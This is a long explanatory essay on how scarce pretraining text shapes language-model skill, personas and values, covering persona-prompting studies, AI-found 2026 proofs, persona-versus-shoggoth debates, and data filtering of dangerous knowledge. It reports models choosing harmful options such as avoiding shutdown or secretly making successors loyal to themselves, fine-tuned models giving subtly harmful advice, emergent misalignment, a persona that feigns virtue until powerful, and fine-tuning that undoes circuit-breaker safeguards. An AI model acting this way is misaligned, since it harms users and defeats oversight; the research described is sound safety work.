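Adding skill helped most when the game began with random moves. Karvonen suggests that a random opening looks like bad play, so the network predicts more bad moves. The readout classified 99.4% of such games as low in skill, which supports this explanation. Adding skill corrected the network's estimate of the players' skill and restored some of the ability it already had.

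In games with a normal start, the adjustment raised scores by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Karvonen's explanation is that the average player in the training data was already stronger than the network, so the network had little unused ability to bring out. Subtracting skill worked in every case, presumably because a network can always play below its ability.

In some settings, a model can outperform the best example in its training data when prompted for a better result. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that learns from recorded attempts at a task, each labelled with its score. When given a target score higher than any in its training data, it can sometimes outperform every recorded attempt. Ordinary text rarely has such precise labels, so a model has to infer quality from other clues.

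### Expert personas in prompts

Many users tell a chat model that it is an expert, hoping to get better answers. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Vicuna-13B, an early open model, on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model was asked which answer it would choose if it were, for example, an expert in high school computer science. It did best as an expert in the subject of the question, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated one.

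Personas made less difference on questions that were too hard for the model. In high school macroeconomics, for example, the subject-expert persona did little better than random guessing. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't know how to solve such tasks well, whichever persona it adopts.

The study also compared personas only with other personas, including "student" and "average person", and did not test the model without a persona. The gap could therefore mean that the right persona only avoids a loss caused by the wrong one. Other results show that a persona can easily lower performance. An image classifier that relied on ChatGPT's descriptions of types of car identified only about 4% of cars correctly when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old, compared with 54.9% when it wrote as a 20-year-old.

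In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared expert personas with no persona, using nine open-weight models and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Simple instructions such as "You are an expert in math" did not significantly improve average performance. More specific personas, which another model wrote for each question, did. For example, the persona for a question about ancient Crete might be an expert in Minoan civilization. These personas may help partly because they indicate what the question is about.

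Even specific personas did not help on every task. One model got worse on 22% of tasks when it played highly specialised experts, twice the share on which it improved. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could do much more damage, sometimes lowering accuracy by almost 30 percentage points.

Personas may improve the form of an answer more than its accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that every version of an expert persona tested lowered accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions. On open-ended tasks, longer expert personas improved ratings in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information, but lowered them in coding and mathematics. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) summarizes earlier studies and likewise concludes that personas do not always improve performance.

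These results seem to conflict with the success of the "Professor Smith" prompt on TruthfulQA. Differences in the models' default behavior probably explain this. An early model with a plain prompt often repeated popular mistakes, but post-training has since taught assistants to answer as well as they can without such a prompt. Calling the model an expert then helps little because, as in Karvonen's games with a normal start, the model already uses most of its ability.

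### Asking for work beyond the best human

A prompt could also describe work better than anything a person has produced. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses what would happen if a model responded to such a prompt purely as a predictor, treating it as evidence about the world and continuing it with the most likely text.

Such a model could have a superhuman ability and still not use it. If nobody alive could do the task, the most likely continuation is a failed attempt or an excuse. When the researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, which is a reasonable prediction of what a real article with this title would contain. When they added that the article was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised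 a full solution. But a text that claims to solve a problem may be no better than one that admits failure, and the researchers could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt.

Another approach is to ask a model for an article from the future, when people may have solved the problem. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that models trained on undated text will write what someone today would write while pretending to be from the future. GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022 but accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. The researchers suggest labelling all training text with its true date and web address, so that a prompt could specify a future date more convincingly.

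If a prompt does lead the model to treat the work as real and superhuman, the model may infer that an AI wrote it. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game had most likely been played by two exceptional people, but by 2022 a strong enough game was almost certainly the work of a computer. The same reasoning applies to research or any other task, and it becomes stronger as AI improves.

Some invented numbers show how quickly the inference can change. Suppose a model initially gives a 1% probability to an AI author and 99% to a human one. Suppose also that one in 1,000 texts by AIs is as good as the prompt implies, but only one in 10 million texts by people. The odds of an AI author are then:

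(0.01 × 1/1,000) / (0.99 × 1/10,000,000) ≈ 101

The probability of an AI author has risen from 1% to about 99%. The model can make this inference without any examples of superhuman AI in its corpus, as long as it understands that such an AI could exist. Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about which AI the model would then predict, because it might be one that wants to manipulate its readers.

A model does not gain a superhuman author's skill by inferring that such an author wrote the text it is continuing. A person can try to write what a superintelligence would write, but will produce only a human guess. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same of a model less capable than the AI it imitates, though they warn that even an imperfect imitation of a hostile AI could be dangerous.

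They therefore advise against asking a model for more than it can do. Developers could try a series of prompts that imply better and better work, measure the quality of the results, and stop when it no longer improves. Beyond that point, a more ambitious prompt would make the model more likely to imitate an AI author without improving the work.

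## Whether assistants beyond human skill are still characters from the text

In 2026, AI systems solved problems that no author in their training text had solved. Any limit that pretraining frequency places on competence has to be consistent with this.

One of these problems is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms classes takes about n² steps, and decades of research had barely improved on it. Computer scientists came to assume that no method has a smaller exponent, and they used this assumption, the 3SUM hypothesis, as evidence that many other problems are hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted it with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. They also refuted the matching hypothesis about finding the shortest routes between all pairs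 of points in a network, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. The gain is purely theoretical for now. Even ignoring constant factors, a list would need about 10^376 numbers for the new 3SUM method to take half as many steps as the old one.

An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that are secure only if a related problem is hard. Claude instead found a fast way to solve that problem. It wrote 16 million tokens in the session, roughly the length of 120 novels, with no human input. Claude later verified the main results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

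In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of another famous conjecture, the local smoothing conjecture, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture dates from 1991 and holds roughly that waves can focus sharply only for brief moments. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. According to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension by introducing a new auxiliary equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how large a set must be to contain a line segment pointing in every direction. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case of that conjecture only in 2025.

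### What these results do to the frequency argument

The results rule out the version of the frequency argument in which a model can reach a given level of skill only if its training data includes text by an agent with that skill. If that were true, no model could have found these proofs.

These results are weaker evidence against the version of the claim about text that exercises an agent's skills. The 3SUM algorithm is mostly a new combination of published parts. It starts from a 1982 method for multiplying matrices, which applies a small algebraic identity repeatedly, so the calculation branches like a tree. The new step is to skip every branch that leads only to unneeded entries of the product. Other researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM into a problem of this kind, mostly as evidence that the second problem was hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches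 with other identities, without success. In Abreu and colleagues' terms, this looks more like skill generalization, which combines knowledge from different sources, than skill discovery.

The new equation in the local smoothing proof may be closer to discovery, but outsiders can't check how much of it has precedents in the training data. The results also don't show what a base model could do, because the systems that produced them had extensive post-training. Mathematics is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, since a program can check many of the answers. There are far fewer checkable results to reward when training a model to play a rare agent skilled at running a company or calming a hostage-taker.

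People had not found these algorithms themselves, but other researchers could quickly understand and extend the work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not improve the corresponding methods for finding four or more numbers that sum to zero. Within weeks, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) improved them for every odd count and gave a different algorithm for 3SUM itself. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted another central assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

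### Superhuman skill and a human-like character

Some of this work came from systems much like ordinary assistants. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot. The Assistant is the persona that answers such queries. Researchers disagree about whether a system that outperforms every character in its pretraining text can still be described as one of them.

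One position is that personas stay close to the pretraining text and therefore can't be highly capable. A system capable enough to take over the world would have moved far from that text, so its persona would have little influence on what it did. Supporters point out that the exact wording of a prompt affects the quality of an answer much less than it used to, which they see as a sign that reinforcement learning has already moved models away from their pretraining text.

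The reply is that a model can represent the Assistant as having abilities no human has while keeping its character human-like. It already does this on a small scale when the Assistant uses tool syntax that no person in the corpus knew. Fiction does something similar with Superman, who can fly but is otherwise recognisably a farm boy from Kansas. However, a comic's writers only have to say that Superman flies, while a model playing a superhuman mathematician has to produce a working proof. The skill to do that likely comes from reinforcement learning, but the Assistant's personality need not come from there too.

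The point about prompts is weaker than it looks. A modern assistant probably uses most of its ability without a special prompt, but it would do so whether its default behaviour came from a stable persona or from something unlike a persona. Some defenders of personas even count the reduced need for special prompts in their favour, because a person would also understand a clumsily worded request.

The two sides are making partly different claims. The mathematical results are strong evidence that an assistant's skills can exceed those of every character in its corpus, but they provide almost no evidence about its own persona. Claude's task was to verify and improve the constructions, but it decided to attack the problem underlying the cryptography. A curious cryptographer might do this, but a system with no persona might too.

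### Where an assistant's agency comes from

Marks and colleagues put the question in terms of agency, by which they mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring the preferred outcome about. They describe a range of views on where an assistant's agency lies:

- On the *operating system* view, the network only runs a simulation, and all the agency belongs to the characters in it.
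- On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a mask.
- On the *router* view, which lies between them, a simple mechanism chooses among personas. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, for example, it might learn to switch to whichever persona held a user's attention, although no single persona had that aim.

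If the operating system view is right, developers need only understand the Assistant to predict what the system will do. If the shoggoth view is right, the system could really be playing an Assistant with good character, but developers could infer little from that about how the system would act in an unfamiliar situation.

Agency can arise without personas. AlphaZero learned from self-play alone and had no characters to imitate, so whatever agency it has can't be persona-like.

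Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect language models to be different. The first is that post-training may mostly draw out what pretraining has already taught, which would leave less room for a new kind of agent to form. The experiments on reinforcement learning gave mixed evidence on this, and a 16-million-token search that ends in a new algorithm makes it harder to believe that post-training adds little.

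Their second reason would hold even if post-training taught the model a great deal. Pretraining has already taught the model to represent many agents pursuing many goals, so adapting one of them is an easy way to do well in post-training. Most post-training also consists of dialogues in which the Assistant behaves as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. Marks and colleagues compare adapting an existing agent to evolution's reuse of the same forelimb bones for arms, wings and flippers. A chess network has no such agents to adapt, so its example doesn't settle the matter for language models.

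Both reasons could weaken. Much more post-training would give a model more opportunity to develop agency unrelated to any persona. Personas might also stop being the easy solution if developers trained models for work unlike anything a person does, such as reading industrial sensors or directly running equipment in hundreds of factories. Proving theorems, by contrast, is a human activity, done in human notation, with a long written record, so the results of 2026 test the persona account less severely than one might expect from their difficulty.

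However, text about earlier assistants enters the pretraining data of later ones, and it already appears to influence the personas they adopt. Future models can therefore build on a concept of an AI assistant that grows more detailed with each generation. Superhuman assistants will presumably also become less rare in the text. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper describes how Claude found the algorithm, so a model trained on it in 2027 will have at least one example of an AI doing mathematics that people had failed to do.

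Marks and colleagues did not find that the persona account became less useful for understanding assistants during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. They based this on their impression rather than a measurement, and published it in February 2026, before the results described above.

They also report an experiment that is hard to reconcile with the simplest views. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to flip a coin. If it came up heads, the model would have to solve a problem about dice, and if it came up tails, the model would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the *user's* text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, the post-trained model generally gave a higher probability to the outcome that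 led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave both outcomes about the same probability.

A pure simulator would not favour heads, because the Assistant's preferences don't affect how a user's coin lands. The result therefore counts against the strictest version of the operating system view. But the preference is one the Assistant would have, not an alien one, and post-training may just have spread the Assistant's preferences into text where they don't belong. In most other text outside a chat, post-trained models still write much as base models do, which counts against a strong form of the shoggoth view.

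### Values that no text demonstrates

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* assumes that the persona account is roughly right and argues that it will still fail for a superintelligence. The paper grants that reinforcement learning might make a model superintelligent, so its argument doesn't rely on any limit on competence. It relies instead on the lack of examples of how a good superintelligence would behave.

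The essay compares a base model to a market in which many small programs bet on the next piece of text. Pretraining makes the accurate programs rich, including those that predict various kinds of people. Training the Assistant to be helpful then takes few examples, because it only moves money between programs that are already rich. But no program has become rich by predicting a real superintelligence, so training would have to build that agent's judgement from something else.

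A superintelligence would also have concepts that no writer in the corpus had. The author illustrates this by asking what a virtuous Claude of 2026 would think about "plorking humanity's greenge". The nonsense words stand for a choice that those writers could not have described, so a character formed from their text has no opinion on it, and the model would have to extrapolate.

People would also have to extrapolate if they became far more intelligent. But the essay's author expects their values to end up different from a model's, because people learn values through a different process from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. If human values are complex and easy to get slightly wrong, a model that extrapolates differently from people will probably not arrive at them.

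In the discussion that followed, the author proposed how frequency itself could cause the drift. Suppose a model reasons about as well as an exceptionally intelligent person, with some attempts better and some worse. The parts of the network that learned to predict people will be more active in the worse attempts, because the corpus contains far more writing at that level. Reinforcement learning rewards the better attempts, so it gradually weakens those parts.

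The rule given earlier for GRPO shows how this might work. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts succeed, and a human-like pattern is active in 3 of the successes and 6 of the failures. Its rate in successes minus its rate in failures is:

3/8 − 6/8 = −0.375

Training would therefore discourage the pattern, even though nobody objected to it. The numbers are invented, and no experiment has shown that the patterns that carry a model's values behave this way. If those patterns were equally active in good and bad attempts, the difference would be zero and training would not change them.

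### Replies to the extrapolation argument

One commenter on the essay points out that people would have no example of a kind superintelligence to copy either. Most plans for making humans more intelligent could fail for the same reason, so the problem is not specific to language models. This weakens the comparison with humans, but it is no reason to worry less about the models.

Another commenter doubts that a model will reach a point where it notices that it is superintelligent and has to guess how such a being would behave. Developers alternate between training for ability and training for character, so the motivations they have strengthened should mostly persist as ability grows. On this view, the danger is a persona that was never good. A model that had learned to display virtue without caring about it might behave well until it was powerful enough not to need human approval. If so, developers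 already have to worry about which persona they have selected, even at today's level of ability.

The same commenter later described reinforcement learning as mostly improving skills that serve whatever goal a user sets. On this view, it might weaken human traits such as distractibility and wishful thinking, and strengthen diligence, without affecting what the model cares about. This is the most direct answer to the author's mechanism, because it separates the human-like patterns that cause mistakes from those that carry values. But it assumes the two can be separated inside the network, which neither side has shown.

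Several people pointed out that novels contain benevolent superintelligences, such as the ships' minds in Iain Banks's Culture series, and that developers could add many more such stories. The author answers that a human wrote every one of them, so the text contains a person's idea of a superintelligence and not the output of one. This answer is convincing for competence, since no novelist can supply a proof that no human has found. It is less convincing for values, because a writer doesn't have to be powerful to show a powerful agent sparing someone it could easily crush. Marks and colleagues likewise recommend adding examples of traits that are rare in fiction but desirable in an AI, such as being comfortable with being turned off.

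Stories can teach a value without showing how it applies in every case. One commenter observed that agents of very different intelligence can all have compassion for sentient beings. The essay's author replied that a smarter agent might revise its idea of which beings are sentient. If it concluded that human babies weren't, an agent that valued sentience as such would stop caring about them, while most people would keep caring about babies and give up the definition. The author worries about cases like this, where the concept used to express a value no longer matches the value. The corpus can't show how to handle the ones nobody has thought of.

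A more practical proposal is to delay the extrapolation as long as possible by training trustworthy AI systems to do safety research at about human level, since the corpus does represent characters of that ability. These systems would then work on aligning anything more capable. The results of 2026 make this plan harder to define, because a system can already be far ahead of any mathematician in some respects and ordinary in others. There may be no stage at which it is human-level at everything that matters.

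In this dispute, a shortage of pretraining examples is a safety hazard, although it seemed protective when the question was competence. Reinforcement learning can supply missing skill wherever success can be checked, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a superintelligence has extrapolated human values correctly. The shortage could therefore leave such a system's values poorly determined while doing little to limit what it can do.

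### Observations that would favour each side

The persona account would gain support if an assistant's known character predicted its behaviour on superhuman tasks as well as on ordinary ones. For example, researchers could measure how honest a model is about failed attempts at easy problems, then test whether it is equally honest about failures in proofs that no human reader can follow unaided. The persona account would lose support if models developed stable aims that fitted their training rewards but no recognisable character, especially if those aims also appeared outside the Assistant's text.

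Evidence from inside the network could also help. If the representations of character formed in pretraining still influenced a model's choices during its most advanced work, that would favour the view that the model is still playing a persona. Finding no such influence would be harder to interpret, since some technical tasks may not require much personality.

One commenter suggested testing the argument about values by comparing a model's values before and after large amounts of reinforcement learning on reasoning. Little change would support those who expect motivations to persist, while steady drift as ability grew would support the essay's author. But a model could show little change on every familiar question and still extrapolate badly on unfamiliar ones.

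A closer test would use concepts that are new to the model but familiar to the people judging it. *Talkie* was trained on text from before 1931, which contains almost nothing about computers or organ transplants. Researchers could teach it the relevant facts, but no opinions, through later training, then compare its views on data privacy or organ donation with the views people later formed. A close match would show that a character learned from text can extend its values to at least some situations the text's writers never imagined. A poor match would be more informative, because the step from 1930 to the present is much smaller than the step to a superintelligence.

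## Whether scarce text limits how well a model plays a dangerous agent

An AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to sabotage its operators' work or help someone spread a disease. Some people already have the necessary abilities. The AI would need an inclination to cause harm, specialist knowledge of how to do it, and general skills such as planning and persuasion. Of these, scarce pretraining text seems most likely to limit the specialist knowledge.

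### Inclination and text about AI

The pretraining corpus contains plenty of text about rogue AIs, most of it fiction. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this text makes a model more inclined to behave like a rogue AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data, changing only the material about AI. One model received the ordinary mixture. For another, they used keywords to remove documents about AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more received the ordinary mixture plus synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the text, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

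The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with one safe and one harmful option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The harmful option always offered some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like 2,671 of these but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option.

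| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the model less likely to choose harm, but adding examples of good behaviour reduced harmful choices much more. Adding examples of bad behaviour had only a small effect, and none in situations the documents didn't cover. A model that chose at random would pick the harmful option 50% of the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect indifference or confusion more than a preference for harm. The drop to 9% with good examples added is much harder to explain that way. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. Such characters are presumably rare in ordinary text, but when documents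 about them made up 1% of the corpus, the model usually acted like them.

The effect survived post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose harm 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained on more text about badly behaved AIs also chose harm less often than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target a bad behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. They didn't use reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which is now a large part of post-training at the leading companies, so they can't say whether the effect would survive it.

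The added text also worked when it came late in training. In one run, the researchers added 500 million tokens about well-behaved AIs during the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, this model chose harm 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had received about ten times as much of this text, spread throughout its training. A developer could therefore change a model's inclination to choose harm without repeating pretraining, though the added text lowered average scores on ordinary ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

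All these figures measure propensity. A model needs no skill at sabotage to choose a sentence that describes it, and the researchers acknowledge that models of this size lack the abilities needed for more realistic tests.

### Inclination from a hundred stories

Fine-tuning can change a model's inclination with even less text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes rude, and the adviser responds with subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. In the other 5,900, both people stay polite and the advice stays good.

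Another model then played a user asking the fine-tuned model for advice in situations the stories hadn't covered. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user insulted it partway through, and in none when the user stayed polite. The original GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice to rude users 0.3% of the time, and a version fine-tuned only on the harmless stories did so 0.9% of the time.

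A hundred of these stories contain at most about 100,000 words, roughly the length of one novel. They taught the model *when* to give bad advice, but they can't have taught it much about medicine, finance or home safety, which were among the subjects tested. In one conversation, after being insulted, the model told a user to bypass a circuit breaker that kept tripping. Giving that advice takes no more knowledge than explaining why a house needs a circuit breaker.

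The Assistant generally picked up more habits from characters who resembled it, which the paper calls the *affinity effect*. In another experiment, some stories had helpful characters who started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while other stories had dismissive characters who talked about crows. After fine-tuning, the Assistant tended to talk about bees. A count of all the text about dangerous agents could therefore mislead, because a few stories about a courteous adviser who harms his clients might influence an assistant more than many stories about killer robots.

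These results don't obviously conflict with the persona selection model, although the paper suggests they might, because every character in the stories was human and the Assistant is not. The persona selection model allows the Assistant to share traits with human characters, so a language model could reasonably treat a helpful person's habit as evidence about helpful characters in general.

A model can also become inclined to cause harm without training on any stories. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises the original 2025 study, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave malicious advice and said that humans should be enslaved. OpenAI researchers later linked this behaviour to a feature of GPT-4o's internal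 activity they called the "toxic persona". The feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening it makes the model misbehave.

This fits the idea that the insecure code shifts the model towards a type of character it learned about in pretraining. The code didn't have to mention enslaving anyone to have this effect. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by adding documents about well-behaved AIs to pretraining, but this didn't work. These experiments also measured only propensity, not competence, since a model can declare that humans should be enslaved without having a workable plan to do it.

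### Removing specialist knowledge

Some harmful acts require facts that few people know and relatively few documents contain. A model that can't learn these facts will be bad at such acts, however strongly it is inclined towards them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to create this kind of ignorance by removing text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters.

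The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from relevant biology papers. It removed about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of mid-training documents, including a lot of harmless science. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep some of the flagged mid-training documents, which reduced the share removed from mid-training to about 5%.

To measure what the models knew, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as the genetics of viruses. The questions are harmless, but the answers indicate whether a model knows the surrounding field. A model can score 46% without that knowledge by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each possible answer separately, without seeing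 the alternatives. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning showed no clear decline.

The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects stayed low through 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. One such safeguard, *circuit breaking*, disrupts the model's internal activity when a harmful topic comes up. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models. This is probably because circuit breaking only blocks access to knowledge that is still in the network, while a filtered model has little of that knowledge to recover.

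But 305 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the text these models were originally trained on. A developer or a well-funded attacker could train for much longer, and the experiment doesn't show how much longer would be enough. O'Brien and colleagues expect that obtaining good text would be harder. The dataset they used has about 24,000 documents, and making it, along with related datasets and tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000.

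Filtering gave much less protection when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when they received the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstract, so it complements filtering. However, no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the abstract.

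An agent that can search the web could therefore look up many of the facts that a filter removed. But finding an answer in an abstract requires only ordinary reading comprehension. The test didn't measure whether a model can choose among conflicting methods or work out why an experiment failed, which takes much more expertise. *Talkie*, for example, couldn't learn to program from the Python functions in its prompt. Filtering is probably more effective against skills that depend on a whole body of literature than against facts that fit in a paragraph.

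O'Brien and colleagues don't expect filtering to work as well on inclinations as on technical knowledge. Other researchers have removed toxic text from pretraining and found that the finished model was sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a technical fact is precise and comes from few documents, while toxicity requires no exact knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text. Tice and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since a model that had read almost nothing about AI still chose the harmful option 31% of the time.

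### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is wasteful, because a page about hydroponic farming may contain only one sentence about salmonella. It can also miss short passages in the documents that remain. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but some contained short French passages, and the model learned a little French from them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. In the most thorough version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and never trained the model to predict it. They tested models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

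The largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on questions from two medical exams. When they answered ordinary health questions in their own words, a judge model rated their answers at most about a tenth as correct as an unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Filtering made the models slightly worse at biology but left them about as good at other subjects. After the same training to refuse health questions, a model with its medical tokens removed refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally.

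Further training could restore the missing knowledge. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers, the models eventually predicted medical text as well as unfiltered ones. At 1.8 billion parameters, a filtered model needed about 13 times as much text to reach that point as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through *unlearning*, a procedure that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. Larger models needed less of this text than smaller ones as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford also report that most of the gains from filtering come early. They conclude that a developer could add the knowledge back fairly efficiently, without retraining from scratch, to make a version for trusted users.

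### Why filtering costs larger models more

Rathi and Radford compared models of different sizes by asking how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the computing power if the filter removed documents, and less than 1/7,000 if it removed tokens. In both cases the reduction was greater for larger models, so filtering appears to become more effective with scale.

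This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models learn rarer tasks, which suggests that a larger model should be better at learning from whatever medical text the filter missed. Huang and colleagues held a task's frequency constant and varied the size of the model, while Rathi and Radford compared filtered and unfiltered models trained with the same computing power.

A simplified calculation shows how both findings can be true. Leave out the part of the loss that no model can avoid, and suppose that the rest falls as computing power C rises:

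unfiltered loss = A / C^b

filtered loss = A′ / C^b′

Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which filtering slows learning:

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − b′ / b)

Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models had the smaller exponent, so b′ is less than b and the slowdown grows with C. Suppose b is 0.10 and b′ is 0.05. With 100 times the computing power, the unfiltered model's loss falls by 37% and the filtered model's by 21%. The filtered model improves, as Huang and colleagues would predict, but the slowdown becomes ten times as large because the unfiltered model improves more.

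Huang and colleagues' utility rule may also explain this. A small model has room only for the most useful parts of medicine, which it may learn from a little text. A larger model also has room for many less useful parts, so it can lose more when the text is removed.

How much the filtered model can do matters more for safety. When developers divide compute efficiently between parameters and data, the compute needed grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, so the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 21 million. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation beyond the models tested. For document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 330 million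 parameters.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from examples in a prompt. Their best classifier's labels differed from the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. They also found that an imperfect classifier could work well if they set it to remove more text, though the model then learned everything else somewhat less well.

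Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15 relating a model's size to the rarest facts it can learn, which can be used to estimate roughly how much an imperfect filter helps. If a filter removes 90% of the text containing a fact, the fact becomes ten times rarer, and a model needs about 10^(1/1.15), or 7.4, times as many parameters to learn it. The exponent comes from invented biographies and may not apply to biology. On this estimate, though, an imperfect filter only raises the size at which a model learns the fact. To still prevent learning after a thousandfold increase in parameters, the filter could miss no more than about one relevant document in 2,800.

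### The skills a villain borrows

A dangerous agent's general skills are much harder to remove, because harmless agents use the same ones. A fraudster has to work out what a victim believes and choose words that will win their trust. Salespeople, teachers and novelists do this too, and they write far more. An AI planning a long sabotage operation would have to break the work into steps and recover from setbacks, and engineers often write about doing both. Filtering out all text about planning and persuasion would leave a model nearly useless.

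If models learn these skills mostly from harmless text, a shortage of villains in the corpus shouldn't stop them from playing one competently. But current assistants seem to play villains worse than heroes. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took scenes from a large collection based on fiction and sorted the characters into four moral types. They gave models a description of each character and scene and told them to play the character. Another model then deducted points for anything out of character.

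The test used 200 characters of each type, so every type counted equally, even though some types were much rarer than others in the full dataset.

| Type of character | Share of the full dataset | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Scarcity explains these scores poorly. The models played egoists much worse than moral paragons, even though egoists are more common in the dataset. Villains are about ten times rarer than egoists but scored only 0.09 points lower. The dataset is a collection of fiction, and the proportions could be different in the models' pretraining text, but selfish people are hardly rare in either. The models also had each character's description, which in earlier experiments could make up for most of what a model didn't know about an obscure character.

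Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches assistants to be honest and considerate. The mistakes they describe support this explanation. In one scene, two scheming rulers from a fantasy novel try to outmanoeuvre each other. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote this as a shouting match, with open insults and threats of violence. GLM-4.6, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote a tense conversation full of hints and subtle provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 had presumably learned how schemers talk, but its safety training may have discouraged deception more strongly than anger. Villains with simple, violent personalities were often among the easiest to play.

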